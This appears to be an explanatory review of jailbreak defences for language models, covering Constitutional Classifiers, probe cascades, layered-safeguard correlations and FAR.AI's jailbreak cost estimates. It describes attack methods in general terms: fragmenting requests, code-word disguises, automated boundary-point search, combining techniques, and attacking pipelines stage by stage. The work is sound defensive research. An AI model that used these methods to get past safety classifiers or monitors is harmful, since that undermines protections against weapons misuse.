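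The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. This amounts to 19 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. The classifiers also increased computing costs by 23.7%, mostly from processing inputs, since the average exchange contained about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output.

Chemists would notice the classifiers more than other users. The model itself refused 3.6% of a set of real conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written by specialists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the errors arose partly because small models were not good enough at advanced chemistry.

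### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, which required feeding the model parts of one answer and changing the technique for some other questions. The other two got all the answers by methods that did not qualify as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

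The share of participants who got through depends on who is counted. Anthropic's figures of 339 participants and about 3,700 hours include only people who passed at least one level, and about 1.2% of them cleared the challenge. In all, 13,960 people tried it, spending more than 10,000 hours on over 800,000 chats. For a defender, the one universal jailbreak matters more than the percentage, because its discoverer could share it with people who would never have found it.

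Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

### Reading the reply in context

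*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material and have the model reassemble it, so the request never reached the input classifier in one piece. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent names for dangerous substances. The output classifier did not receive the user's instructions, so it could not identify what the names stood for.

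Such disguises can make the model worse at its task. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find other methods that reduce performance even less.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier. It scores the input first, as before, and then keeps scoring the reply in small batches together with the conversation that led to it. A reply that seems to be about food flavourings is more suspicious if an earlier message defined "flavouring" as a code word.

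To compare designs, the researchers counted high-risk attacks, defined as those that succeeded on more than five of eight questions. An attack again succeeded on a question if the answer had at least half the detail of an undefended model's answer. Testers found 13 high-risk attacks on the older design in 695,000 attempts, and four of them succeeded on all eight questions. They found two on the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts, and one succeeded on all eight. That attack took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four on the older design. But the exchange classifier used a larger model to read replies, so it needed 50% more computing than the older design.

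### The cost of a cascade

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to have an expensive classifier read all of them. A cascade puts a cheap classifier first and sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive stage costs c₂, and a share e of the traffic goes on to the second stage, then the average cost is

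c₁ + e × c₂.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and the expensive classifier costs one cent per exchange.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | First stage | Second stage | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive classifier reads everything | none | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Small model at 0.3 cents, then 10% escalated | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
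| Nearly free first stage, then 5% escalated | about $0 | $500 | about $500 |

In the middle row, the small model is cheap but accounts for three-quarters of the bill because it processes every exchange. Escalating fewer exchanges would save at most another $1,000, so large savings require a cheaper first stage.

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms. In this example, it passes on 100,000 exchanges a day, almost all of them harmless, but users notice nothing unless the second stage also flags their exchange. Missed attacks are a bigger problem because they never reach the second stage. Suppose that 100 of the million exchanges are harmful, that the second-stage classifier would catch 90 of them if it checked every exchange, and that the first stage misses five. If the second stage would have missed the same five, the cascade still catches 90. If it would have caught all five, the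 cascade catches only 85. The first stage's threshold for flagging an exchange should therefore be low.

Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade had proportions similar to those in the middle row. Its first stage was about a third the size of its second and escalated roughly 10% of the traffic, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the computing. The cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, although a newer, more efficient second-stage model alone would have given a threefold saving. Testers found five high-risk attacks in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier.

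### Linear probes on the model's activations

To get a nearly free first stage, the researchers used Claude's internal activations, which it has to compute anyway. Every layer of the model produces a long list of these numbers for each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z_t = w · a_t + b, and probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)),

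where a_t is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. This takes very little arithmetic. The researchers calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate model with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

As with the 2025 output classifier, each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Harmful exchanges often have harmless openings, which ordinary training would push the probe to rate as harmful. The researchers therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to e^(z_t), so a token with z = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3. Rating a harmful exchange's opening as harmless then adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless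 exchange adds a lot. The researchers also averaged z over 16 neighbouring tokens during training to keep one odd word from triggering the probe.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, with each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe let about 1.4% of the attacks through, almost matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, whose scores on attacks were more similar. This is some evidence that a probe can reduce the problem of layers sharing blind spots. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same exchanges on which they measured the improvement.

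In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and sends those above its threshold to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

### Results of the 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs, giving the older one a computing cost of 100:

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Production requests refused |
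|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs over 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that it adds roughly 1% more computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

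The refusal rate comes from running the system alongside the live service on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of this traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. But when the researchers rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

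Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours' work. No attack passed on all eight questions. The rate of high-risk attacks was the lowest of the four, but it rests on a single discovery. If the final system were as weak as the older design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, half of their questions, and the Claude models that the classifiers guarded. The saving in computing is much better established than the gain in security.

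### Partial successes and other domains

Anthropic's claim that no tester found a universal jailbreak depends on a demanding definition, under which one attack must pass on all eight questions. The one high-risk attack on the final system passed on six or seven. If it passed on seven, it would be universal under Timm and colleagues' definition, which requires success on more than 75% of requests. An attack that passed on five questions would not appear in the table. Anthropic's definition also doesn't cover an attacker who uses different techniques for different questions.

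How much a partly successful jailbreak helps an attacker depends on the length of the task. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which a project fails if any of its steps fails. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They also assume that someone facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one the other 40%. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the classifiers in this model reduce the chance of success by about five orders of magnitude. Over three steps, the chance of success is 46% with the classifiers and 86% without them. The model also ignores the possibility that someone notices a failed step and asks again, so it probably overstates the classifiers' benefit even on long projects.

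Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, then automated the whole search. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack on Constitutional Classifiers took months to develop but only about $330 and 660,000 queries to run, and that Anthropic confirmed it would have met the bar for a universal jailbreak. Because such an attack needs so many queries, AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic as well as judging each exchange separately.

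Unlike the earlier disguises, this attack also left the model's capabilities mostly intact. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 25 harmful biology requests to three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the latest deployed classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. A provider therefore can't rely on a jailbreak to degrade the model's answers.

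All of these tests concern weapons of mass destruction, so the results don't measure protection against fraud or ransomware, which the 2025 chemical classifier learned to let through. Anthropic uses other defences for those. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer one. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation for possible breaches of Anthropic's usage policy and give it a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for blocking, but it is easier to tolerate in a system that helps reviewers decide where to look.

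## Seven safeguards attacked separately and together

Anthropic's classifiers added a great deal of protection beyond safety training, but one company's results may not hold elsewhere, because the benefit of an extra layer depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the existing ones.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose that one layer lets through a share p₁ of harmful attempts and another a share p₂. The share that gets through both is

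p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. For each attempt, score a layer 1 if it misses and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of the two scores is the share of attempts that both layers miss, minus p₁p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ.

If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of attacks get past both, so an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. If ρ is 0.6, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%, and the average falls to about 16 attempts. If ρ is 1, the share is 10% and the average is 10 attempts.

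Two layers can have a low correlation even when the weaker one contributes nothing, because ρ cannot come near 1 when one layer is much stronger than the other. If p₁ is the smaller share, ρ reaches its maximum of √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))) when the weaker layer misses everything that the stronger one misses. For layers that miss 3% and 72%, this maximum is only 0.11.

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the correlation for real safeguards because they had found no published value for any pair.

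### The safeguards, the models and the attacker

Two of the seven safeguards examine the surface of the prompt. A likelihood filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as gibberish, and a token-anomaly statistic detects unusual tokens. Two more are probes on the target model's activations, one early in the network and one in the middle. A fifth is a guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, which classifies both the prompt and the reply.

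The last two safeguards change how the model answers. A refusal-priming prompt adds a standing instruction that inclines the model to refuse. A perturbation aggregator makes several slightly altered copies of the user's prompt and gets a reply to each. If most replies are refusals, it returns a refusal; otherwise, it returns one of the answers.

The researchers placed these safeguards around two small open models from 2023. Vicuna 7B has weak safety training, while Llama 2 7B Chat refuses far more readily. The test requests came from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs each of 100 forbidden requests with a harmless one on a similar subject.

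The attacker was a program that varied fluent prompts over many rounds and favoured the most promising ones. It could test candidates against the safeguard and submitted only prompts that the safeguard admitted. It also used the probability that the target model assigned to a compliant opening, which a chat user never sees. A typical search went through 720 candidates for each request, and no ban interrupted it. When the target had a safeguard, the search started from prompts already developed against the bare model, so defended models faced a somewhat longer search than undefended ones.

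At the end of each search, a separate model graded the reply to the one prompt the program had chosen. The success rates below therefore apply to whole searches, not individual messages. The researchers ran the full experiment three times with different random seeds, for a total of 300 searches per safeguard.

### Each safeguard alone

On Vicuna, only the guard model made a large difference to the main attack:

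| Safeguard on Vicuna | Success of main attack | Success of second attack | Matched harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

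The aggregator lowered the success rate by 9 points, and the other five safeguards changed it by less than the margin of error. Some of these five do well in easier tests. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 forbidden requests in their plain form but none of the 100 prompts that the search had developed. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in a string of optimised gibberish but no fluent prompts, so a developer who tested it only against gibberish would have seen no failures.

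The second attack used a language model that read the target's replies and reworded the request. It tried only 24 candidates per request, a thirtieth as many as the main attack, and did much worse against most of the safeguards. But it succeeded on 19% of requests with the guard model in place, compared with 22% with no safeguard, so the guard gave almost no protection against it. The researchers think that the guard flagged the main attack's prompts as jailbreak attempts but classified the second attack's rewordings as harmless. The refusal-priming prompt, which had done nothing against the main attack, cut the second attack's success rate by about two-thirds.

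The grading was noisy. When the researchers sent replies to the grader a second time, its verdict changed on 4.7% of them. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, most of them from successful attacks, so a second grader judged those. One of the researchers then judged 618 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts and found 494 harmful, while the graders had found 402. These were mostly the hardest cases, and using his verdicts raised the success rates by at most 6 points. Errors of this size could change the ranking of the weaker safeguards but could not explain the gap between 74% and 3%.

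### Failures on the same requests

Alotaibi and colleagues distinguish three questions about layers: whether attacks on different safeguards succeed on the same requests, whether the safeguards miss the same prompts, and how often an attack on the full stack succeeds.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the correlation across requests ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence that the safeguards share blind spots, because the three attacks had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another even on the undefended model. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.03, which is well within the variation between runs.

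The main reason is that some requests are much easier than others. In the researchers' statistical model, the choice of request explained 69% of the variation in success. When they held difficulty constant, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17. This spread of difficulty slows an attacker who keeps retrying, but it also makes any two layers tend to fail together. The layers are therefore not independent, but the experiment gives no evidence that particular pairs of mechanisms share a weakness.

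The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. For the guard and the likelihood filter, 0.11 is about the highest correlation their success rates allow. Nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter, so the filter added almost no protection.

The paper's first version, which used a single run of each search, reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 and had no undefended runs for comparison. Its searches also shared a sequence of random numbers, so two safeguards that did nothing could face identical searches and appear to fail together.

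### Failures on the same prompts

In a working stack, every layer has to handle the same prompt. The researchers therefore tested each safeguard on all 800 final prompts from one run of the eight searches, including the search against the undefended model.

The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, the token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 and the middle probe blocked 30. Because these four nearly always passed on the model's own reply, their failures matched almost perfectly, with correlations as high as 1. Comparison with the undefended model shows that these filters hardly ever act on such prompts at their chosen thresholds. A designer who saw only the correlations might instead blame a shared blind spot and look for more varied filters.

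The researchers set each threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions from a separate collection. A stricter threshold can stop many more attacks. In the first version of the paper, an attack on the token-anomaly statistic succeeded on 64% of requests at one threshold and 35% at a stricter one, while false refusals hardly changed.

Counting blocked prompts can also mislead. In the same kind of test on Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the pattern of harmful answers was almost the same as with no safeguard because the model would have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts, but far more of them would have worked.

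### The assembled stack

To predict how well a stack would hold, the researchers counted the requests on which separate attacks had beaten every one of its layers. They then attacked the stack itself:

| Stack on Vicuna | Best layer alone | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
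| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six layers without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |

No pair did better than its stronger member alone. All six layers together improved on the best single layer by about 7 points, compared with a predicted 17. Multiplying the six separate success rates, which assumes the layers are independent, would have given 14% and made the defences look much stronger than they were.

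The researchers attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers, but for the pairs, chance in the search can explain most of it. For two attack runs on the undefended model, with p₁ = p₂ = 0.74 and ρ = 0.62, the two-layer formula shows that both runs succeed on the same request 67% of the time. Treating the runs as two layers would therefore credit them with 7 percentage points of protection, although neither run faced a safeguard. The predictions for the pairs contain the same error, because they count a request as safe if either search happened to fail on it.

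With the guard model included, 7 of 300 searches got past the stack, compared with 9 for the guard alone. The difference is far too small to show that the other six layers helped. It doesn't show that they were useless either, because so few attacks got past the guard for them to stop.

Even a perfect defence score may reflect the limits of the search for attacks. In the paper's first version, an attack on six layers without the guard found no working prompt for any of the 100 requests, although attacks on the layers separately had predicted success on 19. In the revised experiment, which used new thresholds and independent searches, the success rate was 57%. Layering can also introduce a new weakness. McKenzie and colleagues confirmed in tests that an attacker can defeat a pipeline one stage at a time when its replies reveal which stage blocked the prompt.

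### How false refusals add up

Overlapping errors help honest users, although they weaken security. If two filters each refuse 10% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they refuse 19%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the filters refuse many of the same requests and the total is only 13.6%. For any number of independent layers, the share refused is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ),

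where each f is the share that one layer refuses alone.

By this formula, the seven safeguards on Vicuna would together refuse 81% of the 100 matched harmless prompts. Tested separately, they refused 60 different prompts between them. Their refusals overlapped considerably, partly because Vicuna refuses eight of the prompts without any safeguard. When all seven ran together, they refused those 60 prompts and another 23 that none had refused alone, for a total of 83.

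The cause seems to be the two safeguards that change how the model answers. The aggregator works on altered copies of the prompt, and in the stack the model reads those copies along with the refusal-priming instruction. The model may refuse a harmless prompt under both changes even if it answers that prompt under either one alone. Testing the layers one at a time therefore underestimated both the burden on honest users and the attacker's success.

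The guard model alone refused 26 of the 100 prompts. With six more layers, refusals more than tripled, but protection against the main attack did not measurably improve.

These prompts are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic because each resembles a forbidden request. The middle probe blocked 26% of them at a threshold that blocked under 2% of ordinary instructions. The stack refused 398 of a separate sample of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke mistaken refusals. It would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests, but probably still far more than the 0.05% that Anthropic's 2026 system refused.

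### A model that refuses more readily

On Llama 2 without safeguards, the main attack succeeded on about 15 of 100 requests, compared with 74 on Vicuna. With all seven layers, it succeeded on none in 300 searches. However, Llama 2 alone refused half of the matched harmless prompts. All seven layers together refused every harmless prompt in both collections, so a program that refused everything would have scored just as well.

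Without the guard model, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the results of the separate attacks. The success rate against the refusal-priming prompt alone had been 5.3%, so here too the extra layers had no benefit that the experiment could detect.

The figure of 15 requests probably makes the bare model look safer than it is. When the program attacked Llama 2 with the aggregator in place, it succeeded on about half of the requests. The researchers then sent the prompts from one of those runs to the model without the aggregator, and 42 of the 100 worked, although the search aimed directly at the bare model had not found them.

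Both models are small and long out of date, and the tests covered single messages rather than whole conversations. Only one of the seven safeguards was a guard model, so we can infer little from the wide gap between it and the rest about how two good classifiers would work together. The method also has trouble with strong defences, because a safeguard that stops nearly everything leaves too few failures to compare with another layer's. This is why most of the correlations on Llama 2 were too unstable to interpret.

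### Layers of different kinds

More recent evidence suggests that filters overlap on newer models too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors, including four guard models and two probes, on requests to Google's Gemma 4 31B. It focused on 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. No attacker adapted the wording to the monitors.

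Adding a monitor usually catches more attacks, but so does loosening the threshold of an existing one, so a fair comparison has to hold the false alarm rate constant. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless chats, the best one missed 153 of the 344 requests. Adding a second monitor reduced this to 108 but raised the false alarm rate to 1.8%. The best monitor alone missed 116 at that rate, so the second monitor accounted for only eight of the extra catches. When all seven together could flag only 1% of harmless chats, they missed 184, more than the best one missed alone.

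Fifteen of the 21 pairs of safeguards missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Karne traces this to the monitors and Gemma both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. Softer wording therefore made Gemma more likely to answer and the monitors less likely to flag harm.

Layers that work in very different ways may overlap less. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied checks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through software tools. One check was a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in a proposed action, such as a command to delete files. The others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested the checks on 560 actions they should block.

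The rules missed 13.4% of these actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, almost exactly the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected under independence. The two-layer formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 for this pair of judges. Pairing judges from different companies gave no clear improvement.

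Yang had too little data to prove that rules and judges are independent, and does not claim to have done so. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the rules and judges overlapped considerably more. The rules were also weak outside the areas they were written for, missing 46 of 87 dangerous actions in a set largely about cloud systems. Nobody was trying to evade the rules, but an attacker who knows their fixed patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

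A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule list's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the list caught no more of the actions that a group of three judges missed. The original rules had already caught between 17 and 28 actions that such a group missed, when Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss. A fourth judge caught at most 13.

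This supports a narrower case for layering, in which each new layer must catch attacks that the existing ones miss, without adding too many false refusals. Of the seven safeguards, the refusal-priming prompt is an interesting candidate to add to the guard model, because it worked best against the attack that the guard handled badly. However, it made Vicuna refuse 39% of the matched harmless prompts. Alotaibi and colleagues ran the second attack only against single safeguards, so their experiment doesn't show whether the prompt and the guard model together would have stopped it.

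## The price of breaking four deployed models

Alotaibi and colleagues tested the seven safeguards on small models from 2023. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, published a test of four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues attacked the models through the providers' APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a model, so they were testing each provider's defences as a whole. They estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak.

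### The test

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so the software drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice. Every combination was static, meaning the software never adjusted the text after a refusal.

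The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions with no stated intent but little legitimate use. Outside experts reviewed these questions. In the other half, the harmful aim is clear.

Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it succeeded on at least half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests with the same pass mark, then tested those that passed on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the 72. The first stage loses few good candidates. If successes are independent, a combination that works on 75% of requests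 passes it about 97% of the time.

An answer counted as a success only if automatic judges rated it as complying, addressing the request and containing at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. The researchers compared these verdicts with human labels for 600 answers. The judges wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attempts but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 90% of a domain's requests would score only about 69% and fail the final stage, so the published counts are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the instructions in the answers were correct.

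### What the search found

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok (6% of the combinations tried) and 18 in Gemini (2%). The red-teamer's combinations produced 385 in Grok (77%) and 231 in Gemini (46%). This suggests that an attacker gains far more from knowing what to combine than from making more attempts. Neither method found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Grok and Gemini were weak in other domains, but neither had a universal jailbreak in biology. When the researchers sent the biology requests in plain form, Gemini's API blocked almost all of them and Grok's blocked about 80% before the model wrote anything. Gemini's API blocked almost nothing in the other domains. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, explains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that companies started with biology and that the line between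 dangerous and harmless questions is clearer there than in chemistry.

But the share of plain requests an API blocks is a poor guide to its robustness against jailbreaks. Grok's API blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests, yet many jailbreaks worked in chemistry. GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked less than 3% of them, yet no universal jailbreak got through. Its protection in chemistry must therefore have come mainly from later layers, such as the model's own refusals or monitoring of its replies.

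### From a search to a price

The best-known figures are the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks that random search found. The cost per universal jailbreak was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000. For cyberattacks alone, the figure for Grok is $24.

In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The paper does not support this, because a jailbreak needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology on Grok.

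An average over 63 discoveries also doesn't describe an attacker who needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore model someone who takes combinations in random order, tests each on a few requests, runs a longer test on the promising ones and stops at the first that passes. His expected cost in one domain is

cost = c × [K₁ + s(K − K₁)] × (V / W) × R,

where c is the average price of an attempt, K₁ is the length of the short test (8 requests), K is the length of the full test (103 requests) and s is the share of combinations that pass the short one. V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number that the researchers expect to pass both tests. R is a correction for near-duplicates, which equals 1 if the successful combinations are all different and grows as they become more alike. The full test needs 103 requests to distinguish reliably between a combination that works 85%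 of the time and one that works 75% of the time.

Suppose that an attempt costs five cents and a tenth of the combinations pass the short test. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination, which costs about 88 cents. If 20 combinations in a pool of 1,000 would pass both tests, he tries an average of 50 to find one, which costs about $44. If R is 2, the estimate doubles to $88, compared with about $515 without the short test.

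The near-duplicate correction is debatable. Someone drawing at random from a fixed pool needs the same number of draws on average to find a success, whether or not the 20 successes resemble one another. The correction makes more sense as a penalty for assuming that a different pool would contain just as many successes.

The formula gives these estimates:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
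|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

Cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest domain to break by the simple division but the most expensive of its four weak domains by the formula. The exact prices therefore depend heavily on the method. The ranking of the models is much more reliable, since it stayed the same under every change the researchers made to the formula's settings.

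### A price for finding nothing

When a search finds no universal jailbreak, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers then replace W with −ln(1 − 0.95), or about 3, by the same reasoning as for a request that never succeeds in 10,000 attempts. If a share r of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is about e^(−1000r), which is 5% when r is 0.003. After 1,000 failures, the researchers can be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in a thousand work. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 combinations on average to find one that works.

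This is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three combinations in a thousand worked, they would have a 26% chance of finding one in their first hundred tries. The bound also applies only to random draws from these 67 techniques.

The $14,200 figure seems less precise than the reasoning behind it, and may be a common cap rather than a separate estimate for each model. Wherever the search found nothing, the figure is the same for all four models, even though the formula includes the price of an attempt, which varies between models. It also stays the same when the attacker skips the short test, although skipping it should raise the cost about thirteenfold if hardly any combinations pass.

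FAR.AI advertises a gap of more than a hundredfold between models, but it compares Grok's $58, calculated by simple division, with a bound calculated by the formula. When both figures come from the formula, the gap in chemistry is still at least 139-fold for Grok but only 46-fold for Gemini.

### Bans and rate limits

The prices include only API charges. Timm and colleagues do not mention account bans or rate limits, so it is unclear whether the providers enforced them, waived them for the researchers or never noticed the activity. In the first stage alone, the researchers sent each model 60,000 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model's release, describes reviews that can end in a ban for accounts that pass certain risk thresholds. FAR.AI also tests models for OpenAI before release, according to the AI Frontiers profile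 *Adam Gleave*, so OpenAI may have treated it differently from an unknown customer.

If the providers waived enforcement for the researchers, the prices measure only the safety training and the classifiers, and a real attacker would pay more. If enforcement was active, the researchers got past it, but the prices still exclude the cost of any replacement accounts.

Account bans make more difference when the attacker has to search for longer. On Grok, about one random combination in 16 worked, so an attacker who tried each on 40 requests would send about 640 requests before finding one. An expert would usually succeed with his first or second combination and might finish before anyone reviewed his account. On Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker who tried 333 combinations on eight requests each would send about 2,700 harmful requests in a single domain, giving account monitoring far more to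 detect. Bans would therefore probably widen the gap between the strong and weak models.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably extract usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues set the standard at the level of defences other developers already use, so a model that fails has weaknesses its developer could have fixed, but passing does not show that a model is secure.

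If Gleave could have only one layer of defence, he would monitor the whole transcript and make the model reason before answering, because a jailbroken model's reasoning usually shows what it is about to do. He also warns that defences that rely on probes can fail together because they all depend on the same activations.

The test includes no harmless requests, so the leaderboard does not measure how often a company blocks honest users. A company could therefore improve its position by blocking far more of them.

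### Jailbreaks that the toolkit missed

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations, but the UK's AISI had already jailbroken it. OpenAI reported on 9 July, days before FAR.AI tested the model, that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and wrote code to exploit them, apparently without weakening its abilities. OpenAI worked to block these specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

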